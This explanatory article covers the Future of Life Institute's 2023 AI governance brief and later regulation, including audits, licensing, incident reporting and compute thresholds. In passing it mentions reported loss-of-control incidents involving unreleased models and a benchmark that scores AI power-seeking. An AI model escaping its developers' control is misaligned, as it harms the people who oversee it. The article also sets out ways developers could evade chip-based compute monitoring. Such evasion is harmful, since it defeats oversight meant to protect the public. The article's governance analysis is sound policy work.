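# "Policymaking in the Pause": the Future of Life Institute's 2023 recommendations for governing advanced AI

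## The pause letter, the policy brief and the first reactions

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* is a 14-page policy brief with seven recommendations to governments on managing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It published the brief on 12 April 2023 and revised it a week later. Three weeks before the brief was published, FLI had released an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The brief drew far less attention than the letter, which became famous.

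Several governments have since passed laws that resemble parts of the brief. This is weak evidence of influence, because FLI itself wrote that the recommendations largely reflected a consensus among AI policy experts, and people who already agree will tend to write similar laws even without a brief.

### What the letter asked for

In its 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". GPT-4, the newest language model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had come out that same month. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, and any system that followed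 them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, explained that the requested pause would leave most research alone and concerned "a very small pool of actors". FLI was not asking anyone to withdraw a product. The FAQs also addressed what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. They said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but they did not specify the threshold.

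FLI dated the letter 22 March, but it became public about a week later. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI counted over 20,000 by the time of the brief, 27,565 on 5 May and eventually 31,810. Some early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cited a report that these included the names of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. FLI attributed this to the letter leaking onto social media before its embargo ended, and began checking new signatures. It also conceded that the genuine signatories did not all agree with every word.

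### Why FLI wrote a brief as well

"Policymaking in the Pause" starts from the premise that competition rewards the AI companies that build fastest, while the levers of governance "are generally slow and deliberate". FLI concluded that a pause would let governments catch up. Since the companies might well refuse, it also concluded that governments needed a list of things to do "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call".

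If lawmakers are as slow as FLI thought, a six-month pause would help them little. FLI admitted that they might not finish the work in that time, but argued that a pause "would hold the moving target still". No pause came, so any legislator who took up the recommendations had to work while the technology kept changing. FLI also cited the ban on biological weapons, the pause on human genetic engineering and the approval of new drugs as cases where governments acted swiftly. These cases suggest that governments can slow a technology down, but they fit less well with FLI's premise that governments are always late.

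Several developments supported FLI's case in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, but an estimate that FLI reproduced put the figure at about eight times that of the next largest model. In early March, someone had leaked LLaMA, a language model to which Meta had restricted access. The European Union was still drafting its AI Act, which would require developers of "high-risk" systems to show that they met set standards before release. Jones (2023), in *Progress on the EU AI Act!*, was still following the draft through committees of the European Parliament at the end of May. The United States had only a voluntary framework, and FLI complained that it let organisations "accept" the risks they create for everyone else.

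Three terms recur in the recommendations and in later laws. A *general-purpose AI system* can do, or be adapted to do, many different tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model; training compute is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. *Model weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a leak is hard to undo.

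The seven recommendations are as follows.

1. Governments should require independent auditors to examine and certify general-purpose systems, systems that took large amounts of compute to train, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, before developers release them.
2. Organisations should get access to large amounts of compute only after completing a risk assessment, and sellers of AI hardware and cloud computing should have to establish who their customers are.
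3. Every country should have an AI agency with the power to demand impact assessments and to act on what they reveal.
4. Developers of general-purpose systems, and of systems for critical functions, should be strictly liable for harm, which means liable whether or not they were careless.
5. Developers should have to put a watermark in their models, a hidden identifying mark that helps them trace a leaked copy.
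6. Governments should spend significantly more on technical safety research, and should reserve for it at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory.
7. Governments should support standards that show where online content came from, require disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot, and ideally oblige AI systems to put their users' interests first.

Most of the April brief expands a single paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's letter, which listed what AI governance should include "at a minimum". FLI split one item, on provenance and watermarks, into two recommendations. It dropped another, a call for well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause. The brief's introduction still mentions disruption as a danger, but no recommendation deals with it.

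### Four positions on the pause

FLI and its signatories based their case mainly on competition. FLI believed that the companies themselves would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. Some of the signatories quoted at the front of the brief were worried about their own field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalled that the Chernobyl accident killed people and also "decimated the global nuclear industry", and he did not want the same to happen to AI research. Peter Stone of the University of Texas wanted only some experience of how people use and misuse the current models before anyone raced to build the next one.

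The sharpest objection came from researchers whose work FLI had cited to support its letter. The letter's first reference is to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They argued that AI's harms are already occurring and result from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

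They agreed with some of the measures on FLI's list and had proposed some of them in 2021, including provenance and watermarking for synthetic media. But they wrote that these "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also distrusted FLI. In the extract that Axbom (2023) posted, they described it as a longtermist organisation, meaning one that gives great weight to the far future, and said they were "dismayed" that so many computing professionals had signed the letter. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She thought the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the largest donor FLI listed for 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

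FLI answered that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges", and that it had supported the EU AI Act and other measures against discrimination and misinformation. This seems a fair description of its policy work, but it is less convincing about the letter, which has a good deal on losing control of civilisation and nothing on discrimination. The brief covers present harms better. Its introduction starts with misinformation and bias, and its examples include a discriminatory credit score and the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error. It is unknown whether the critics influenced this. None of the seven recommendations covers labour practices, which the critics had specifically asked to see addressed.

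Richards (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, on 6 April, opposed a pause and called for "American leadership" instead. He wrote that companies supported "necessary governance structures" but that the United States should not stop while its competitors sped up. He thought it "safe to assume" that undemocratic countries would ignore a pause and use the time to gain an advantage, citing China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and ERNIE Bot, a new chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu.

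FLI had already answered a similar worry in its FAQs. It argued that six months was too short for others to catch up and that nobody wins by being first to launch a system nobody can control. The two sides therefore disagreed about how far behind the rivals were and whether AI was a race anyone could win. Richards did not address FLI's condition that the pause include all key actors. He may have thought it unrealistic, and FLI had no mechanism for getting Chinese companies to join.

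Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone, thought the letter did not go far enough. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in *TIME* on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) said that six months would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He was worried about what happens after AI passes human intelligence, and thought a short pause would do nothing about that. His demand was "Shut it all down", and he wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

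These critics all wrote before FLI published the brief, and their objections apply to it to different degrees. Richards's worry about lost time does not apply to a liability rule or a research budget. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) made its disagreement with proposals like FLI's clear in June, when it told a federal agency that AI governance should be "voluntary" and "risk-based", whereas FLI wanted certification to be mandatory. Yudkowsky's objection, if anything, applies more strongly to the brief than to the letter, since audits and certificates presuppose that companies will keep training larger models.

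### How readers received the brief

The brief itself received little attention. A discussion group held a meeting called *Discuss AI Policy Recommendations* about the seven proposals, and introduced the Future of Life Institute to its members as the people who had "made a splash" with the letter. An online document library catalogued the brief. Few official submissions or scholarly works appear to cite it.

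One early reader, who judged the brief only by how it might affect the risk of human extinction, thought it was good overall and headed in a reasonable direction, but far from anything a legislature could pass. The same reader doubted that watermarking models would help, asking what Meta could have done if LLaMA had carried a watermark, and saw little connection between the seventh recommendation and extinction. It is hard to dispute that the brief was not ready to become law, since FLI specified no penalties, no sum for safety research and no figure for the "large amounts" of compute that would trigger an audit. It left that threshold to new agencies, which did not exist in most countries.

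On 13 April, a day after the brief appeared, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which invited views on how to assure outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". FLI and the agency probably arrived at the same subject separately. The request's docket number contains the digits 230407, which look like a date of 7 April, and agencies do not draft such requests in a day.

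### From certificates to licences

By September the six months had passed. "A pause never materialized," FLI told its subscribers in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, and competition between the companies had, if anything, grown. FLI turned to the AI safety summit that the British government was to hold at Bletchley Park in November. It asked governments there to embrace "hard law" and warned them against focusing only on existential threats or only on current events. The warning evidently reflected the dispute that spring.

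On 21 September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reduced the package to registration of large accumulations of computing hardware, audits of powerful systems, and licences for releasing them. Developers would have to prove their systems "safe, secure, and ethical" to get a licence. FLI presented these as policy recommendations it had already published, and its press release of the same day links to the April brief. In that brief, however, FLI had asked for certificates from accredited auditors, not licences for AI systems.

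The brief already required approval before release, before the word changed from "certificate" to "licence". A developer could not release a high-risk system without a certificate, and had to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks. But a certificate is a finding that a system meets a standard, which an auditor outside government can issue, while a licence is a permission that the state can withhold for wider reasons.

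Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, submitted the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* to a US Senate forum on 24 October (Tegmark, 2023). He asked for audits and "licensure before deployment", with an assessment of whether a system's expected benefits outweigh its harms. Auditors would also review a developer's safety and security protocols before training began, and a licence could limit the publication of model weights. He divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and "uncontrollable" ones, by which he meant systems far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. He wanted no licences for the last group, even for development, until people could be "absolutely certain" of keeping them in check.

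Some of Tegmark's requests were weaker than FLI's April recommendations. In April FLI had wanted governments to deny large amounts of compute to anyone who had not completed a risk assessment. Tegmark asked for registration, which would let the government know who has the chips without stopping anyone from using them. He asked for liability but did not say that it should be strict. He kept the brief's calls for a central federal authority and more money for safety research. He left out the model watermark and the standards for content provenance, although the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had singled out provenance and watermarking as proposals they agreed with.

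Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) renewed its call for a pause in a different form. Its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Framework* (2023) set out FLI's own safety standards and called for an immediate pause on any AI that did not meet them. It contrasted this with the policy of the AI company Anthropic, under which, on FLI's reading, development could continue for as long as companies considered it safe. A pause of this kind has no fixed length and ends when the developer meets the standard. In September 2025, FLI set a stricter condition for the most powerful systems, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

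## Should AI systems need independent approval before release?

FLI's first recommendation would bar a developer from releasing a powerful AI system until an outside auditor had certified it. For general-purpose models, the main AI laws that the European Union and American states have passed since then mostly require developers to test their own models, publish safety plans and report accidents, and none requires outside certification before release. In autumn 2026, however, members of the US Congress began drafting bills that would let the government block a release.

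### From test to certificate

A system would need an audit if it met any one of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) three criteria: being general-purpose, being trained with large amounts of compute, or being likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. The rule would therefore cover a small credit-scoring program. It would also cover a start-up's small chatbot, because FLI's definition of a general-purpose system has no minimum size.

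The auditor would first run the system through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. FLI wanted these to test whether the system could help someone build or use weapons and whether it behaved unethically. For unethical behaviour, it cited MACHIAVELLI, which scores an AI's choices in text adventure games for harm and power-seeking. The developer would then have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks, disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable", and have a plan for limiting the harm from them. An accredited auditor could issue the certificate only after these steps, and the developer could not release the system without it.

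FLI did not say who decides which risks are tolerable. If the developer decides, the scheme has the same weakness as the voluntary American framework that FLI criticised, under which organisations could accept risks on everyone else's behalf. If the auditor decides, a private firm, possibly paid by the developer, makes a choice about public safety. If a government agency decides, the certificate is effectively a licence.

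FLI suggested basing the scheme on "conformity assessments", which the EU has long required for products such as lifts and medical devices. The manufacturer checks the product against set requirements, documents the results and declares that it conforms. For riskier products, an accredited outside organisation called a notified body must also confirm this. The AI Act's requirements include risk management, training data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

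The Act that the EU passed in 2024 leaves most of this work to the provider. It lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including hiring, education and policing, providers assess their own systems. They also do this for credit scoring, which FLI gave as an example of a system with obvious risks. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, providers can choose self-assessment if they follow official technical standards. AI inside products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices, still gets them.

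### Objections to a certificate

A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and in 2023 the tests were very new. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark had been public for six days when FLI cited it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning quoted at the front of the brief, wanted to slow down and improve "the process by which we can audit them". The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, described the dilemma in a passage later quoted in a California State Assembly bill analysis: early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly. This is a good reason to act on weak evidence, but not to trust a system because it passed a weak test.

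Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is safe only because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm, and that the developer's safeguards would not contain a more capable one. FLI's rule requires the developer to demonstrate adequate precautions, so the auditor might have to refuse to certify the model even though it believed the model was safe for now. That could still be the right outcome, since the next model may be more capable and have the same safeguards.

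An audit's value also depends on access, because a developer that chooses what the auditor sees can withhold evidence about its weakest safeguards. FLI asked for independent auditors but did not say what developers must let them see, which looks like a serious gap.

Another objection is cost. An audit takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's, so mandatory certification could protect the companies that FLI most wanted to restrain. Stuart Russell replied, alongside his comparison with Chernobyl, that "insisting on sensible precautions is not anti-industry". That is a fair answer for the industry as a whole, but it does not help a start-up that cannot afford an auditor.

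Legislators have dealt with the burden on start-ups by exempting small companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the main duties in California's SB 53, which apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, reach five to eight companies. This exemption removes most of the burden on start-ups, but it also leaves out much of what FLI wanted to cover, including the small credit-scoring program.

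Others object that a central regulator could be slow or wrong. In 2025 the US senator Josh Hawley backed a bill to fine developers $1 million a day for deploying advanced systems without first complying with a federal evaluation programme. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

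A deadline for the regulator would reduce the delay, but an understaffed agency would not check much before time ran out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal under which a federal agency must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release them if the agency misses its deadline. The institute concluded that such a review is only as effective as the agency's capacity allows.

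### What the enacted laws require

The table compares the EU Act with the best-known state bills on powerful AI models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the other state bills became law.

| Law | Outside examination | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Notified body for some biometric systems and many regulated products; otherwise self-assessment | The notified body, where the Act requires one |
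| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Act requires no audit | No auditor; the European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Annual audit of compliance | No auditor; the state attorney general could have gone to court |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | None required | Nobody in advance; penalties for violations |
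| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None required | Nobody in advance; penalties for violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No auditor; the audit is yearly and separate from releases |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. All providers must document their models. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when the compute used to train a model exceeds a threshold. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluation in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying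 most of them until as late as December 2027.

California's SB 1047 came closer to what "Policymaking in the Pause" recommends than any law the state has enacted. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training began, be able to shut a model down, assess risks and put safeguards in place before release, and undergo third-party audits. But the auditor would have reported on whether the developer had complied, and the developer would still have decided whether to release the model. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill targeted models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

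SB 53 kept the requirement to publish a safety plan but dropped the audit. Developers must follow their plans, but no outsider routinely checks whether they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The RAISE Act has the same weakness. SB 315 partly fixes it by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, the first state law to do so according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026. But developers now release new models every few months, so several could reach the public between audits.

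### The federal position in December 2026

No federal law requires a safety evaluation before release, but the White House has become involved anyway. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement "de facto" licensing and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Sources told CNBC in July that the administration was deciding who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. If the sources were right, companies faced something like a licensing system without public criteria. Such a system has the disadvantages of Ball's veto point and gives the public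 no way to judge whether the checks are any good.

In September, Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, twenty organisations, including FLI, wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also wanted models examined before companies deploy them internally. FLI's 2023 recommendation covered only deployment and focused on powerful systems "deployed at scale". Since then, the organisations wrote, unreleased models had been involved in loss-of-control incidents.

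Also in September, the administration chose a voluntary accord with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. This is the closest federal policy has come to FLI's first recommendation, but the pledges are voluntary and the companies hire their own auditors.

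Three bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) would go further. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
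- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also use independent verifiers, which the government would license, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).
- The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

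MONITOR is closest to the brief because outside organisations do the testing and release depends on the result. SAFE relies on public officials instead of the accredited auditors FLI proposed. These officials would be more independent of the companies, but the government would have to recruit enough of them. One sponsor, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said she wanted "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Hashim judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

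The Future of Life Institute's own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before dangerous systems are "used or deployed" and ban the most dangerous ones. FLI lists Hamza Chaudhry as the author but nobody in Congress as a sponsor, so this is probably a model bill that still needs one. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless someone introduces it again.

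### National agencies and incident records

Auditing requires a body to accredit the auditors and act on what they find, and FLI's third recommendation was for every country to have an AI agency able to do this kind of work. FLI took the design from the economist Anton Korinek, who had published it with the Brookings Institution in 2021. In FLI's summary, Korinek's agency would follow progress in AI and decide which systems are advanced enough to need oversight. It would order impact assessments, in which auditors of a biomedical system, for example, would ask whether it could help create new pathogens. The agency would have the authority to act on the results and would publish general lessons for other developers and the public.

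The EU's AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, fits this description best. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and the Commission can fine providers. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models and publishes research, but it cannot compel companies to cooperate. It does the first and last of Korinek's jobs but lacks the powers for the other two.

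The American institute began in a similar way and has changed its name twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. FLI had worried about auditors' conflicts of interest, but it did not discuss how to protect an agency from political pressure. Such protection matters more if Congress gives the agency the power to block products.

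FLI made one addition to Korinek's list, that agencies should require records of AI safety incidents. One of its two models, the EU's planned AI database, was a poor example because it registers high-risk systems, not accidents. Incident reporting has nonetheless spread faster than certification. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), on a news summary site, said that the White House made reporting mandatory in October without specifying penalties.

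Which failures get reported depends on how the law defines an incident. The state laws would probably miss FLI's example of a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. They cover only the most advanced models and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, generally focus on actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property. The EU's definition is wider and includes breaches of fundamental rights. Agreeing on a definition can also take years. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

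### Public money for safety research

In support of its sixth recommendation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) compared the nearly $100 billion that private investors had put into AI in 2022 with the only about 100 people worldwide who worked full-time on making AI safe and aligned with human intentions. FLI admitted in a footnote that the second figure was probably a lower bound. Another count was much higher, but it included everyone at organisations that did any safety work. The comparison also sets money against people, and most of the money was never meant for research. Still, the field was tiny even if the true number of researchers was several times larger.

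FLI wanted more public money for work on alignment (methods for making systems do what people intend), robustness (making critical systems work reliably in unexpected conditions) and interpretability (trying to explain how a model reaches its output). Advisers in Britain and the United States were already proposing national AI laboratories, but FLI did not explain why safety should get a quarter of their resources. A laboratory could also meet the quota by relabelling much of its ordinary engineering as robustness research, since companies want reliable products anyway.

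Britain's spending has been the most visible. Twelve days after the brief appeared, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and the institute has since said it receives £66 million a year. It also has priority access to the country's public AI computers. This arrangement resembles FLI's idea but does not reserve a fixed share. In 2025 the institute launched a fund for alignment research with an initial £15 million. The United States started with less, as Congress allowed up to $10 million for its institute in 2024. Although Britain's annual funding covers testing as well as research, it is less than a thousandth of the private investment that FLI cited for 2022.

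## Should governments control computing power and copies of models?

The Future of Life Institute's second recommendation would make companies assess the risks of a large model before they could get the compute to train it. The fifth would have developers hide a watermark in each model to trace leaked copies. Lawmakers in Europe and America have since used amounts of compute to decide which developers to regulate, but none of the main AI laws makes access to compute depend on a risk assessment. American controls on chips mostly target China, and legislators seem to have shown little interest in model watermarks.

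### Why FLI chose compute

Audits examine models that already exist, but a limit on compute works earlier, because developers need chips to train a model. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the compute used to train a general-purpose system "largely correlates" with its capabilities and the size of its risks. Governments can also monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because they can count it and it comes from few suppliers. In 2023, training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months.

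Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call a compute threshold an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could fall below the threshold and be missed.

Under FLI's scheme, an organisation's risk assessment would include a detailed plan for reducing the risks, cover what later users might do with the model, and ensure that the organisation checks its own customers. Cloud companies and high-volume chip sellers would check theirs too. Governments would monitor the use of computing power in data centres, and chips would carry firmware (built-in control software) that could alert regulators to an unauthorised training run.

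As with audits, FLI did not say how much compute counts as a large amount, nor who would review the assessment. It asked only for "completion", so a developer could file an assessment that found its model very dangerous and still get the chips. FLI presumably meant someone to approve the assessment, since it also wrote of "unauthorized" training runs. The obvious candidate is the national agency in its third recommendation.

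### How chips could record a training run

For the firmware, FLI relied on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in which the Harvard researcher Shavit (2023) designed a system for detecting large training runs that break agreed rules.

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes a chip and saves the piece of the model's weights in its memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that piece, and stores the hash where the owner cannot change it. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in fake weights just beforehand.
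2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors can then test whether that record would really have produced the saved weights, ideally without seeing the developer's secrets.
3. Governments track AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. Inspectors examine a random sample of each owner's chips, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

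Inspections are necessary because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections. The system would therefore mostly detect violations after they happen, whereas FLI described firmware that raises an alarm.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose the limit is about 10^25 operations and a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which saves its weights once every ten days on average. A training run of that size would occupy about 3,800 chips for a month, so a random inspection would have nearly a 4% chance of picking one of them. Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run at twice the limit. With a limit as low as the compute used for GPT-3, they would need to check about 24,300, because a smaller run needs far fewer chips.

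Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10^25 operations across ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But many of the AI chips sold by 2023 lacked the security features the system needs. Shavit also had no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

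### Which thresholds would have covered GPT-4?

FLI reproduced an estimate that GPT-4 took 7,000% more compute to train than GPT-3, which is 71 times as much. Shavit put GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so the estimate for GPT-4 is:

71 × 3.14 × 10^23 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

This is about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25, and less than a quarter of the 10^26 that American measures have used.

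The two thresholds have different legal effects. The AI Act presumes that models above the EU's threshold pose a systemic risk. Their providers must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, unless they can show that their model is an exception. Providers can still train and release these models. In the United States, President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would initially have used the same threshold, and SB 53 uses it too. These American measures would not have covered GPT-4, although FLI had asked for a pause on anything more powerful than that model.

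Campaigners for international treaties have generally proposed lower limits. The lowest that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed is 10^21 operations, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, used about 300 times that much.

### How long would a threshold work?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match GPT-4 after three years with about 8 × 10^23 operations. At the fastest, a developer could match it after one year with little more compute than GPT-3 took. Both figures are far below the EU's threshold.

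Regulators can lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note that the Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. They suggest adjusting a threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any before it. But a lower threshold covers more developers and, on Shavit's figures, requires many more inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite an estimate that the largest training runs have grown 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, doubling every five or six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models while missing smaller ones that are just as capable.

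Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when people use it. Newer "reasoning" models give better answers when they run longer, so a model below the threshold could become more capable without further training. Barnett notes that very heavy use might still need large clusters that governments could monitor. Ordinary use is much harder to control, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

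Developers might also spread a training run over many clusters, each too small to attract attention. Barnett lists possible responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent developer might disguise the traffic.

Each of these responses would involve more surveillance. Shavit left personal computers out of his system because policing them "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Barnett expects that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could one day train a dangerous model. To delay this, he considers restricting AI research, with regular interviews of researchers about their work. Such powers go far beyond anything FLI proposed in 2023, and a government could easily abuse them.

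Monitoring only the largest data centres would be much less intrusive and would probably work for some years. That makes compute controls a reasonable way to gain time, which is also what FLI wanted from the pause, but they look much weaker as a permanent barrier.

### What the United States has tried

American policymakers have tried several parts of the recommendation separately. Most of the measures that would have applied to training inside the United States have failed, while those aimed at China are advancing.

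| Measure | What it requires, or would have required | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023) | Developers report training runs above 10^26 operations; owners report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Cloud customer checks (proposed in 2024) | US cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models | The Commerce Department appears never to have finalised the rule |
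| SB 1047 (2024) | Operators of large clusters identify customers who buy enough compute to train a covered model, and can shut them off | California's governor vetoed it |
| Export licences (since 2022) | Sellers need permission to ship advanced chips to China and some other countries | In force, with some sales to China allowed case by case |
| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips need location tracking or other checks against smuggling | Due to go into the annual defence bill; not yet law |
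| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months | Due to go into the annual defence bill; not yet law |

Under Order 14110, the government would have learned about a large training run, but the order gave it no power to refuse one. SB 1047 came closest to FLI's know-your-customer check because it covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

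In 2023, FLI complained that export licences did nothing about large stocks of chips inside the United States, and that Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting chips from cloud providers. Only the second complaint has had much effect on policy. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department now has rules on remote access to AI servers, which concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Overwatch bill would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

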